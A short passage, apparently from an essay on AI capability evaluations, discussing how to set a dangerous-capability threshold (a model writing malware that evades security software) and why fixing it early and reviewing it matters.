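Their example is an employee with no hacking experience who attacks critical infrastructure from the inside. One possible threshold is a model's ability to write malicious code and spread it through the network with a high chance of escaping standard security software. This resembles Kane's lifeguard test because the threshold depends partly on the defences.

Fixing the level early means that the experts have to argue about it before they know which answer would let a particular model pass, though it doesn't settle disagreements like the one between Murray's two groups. The threshold in the example would also need regular review, because the corresponding score would rise as security software improved.
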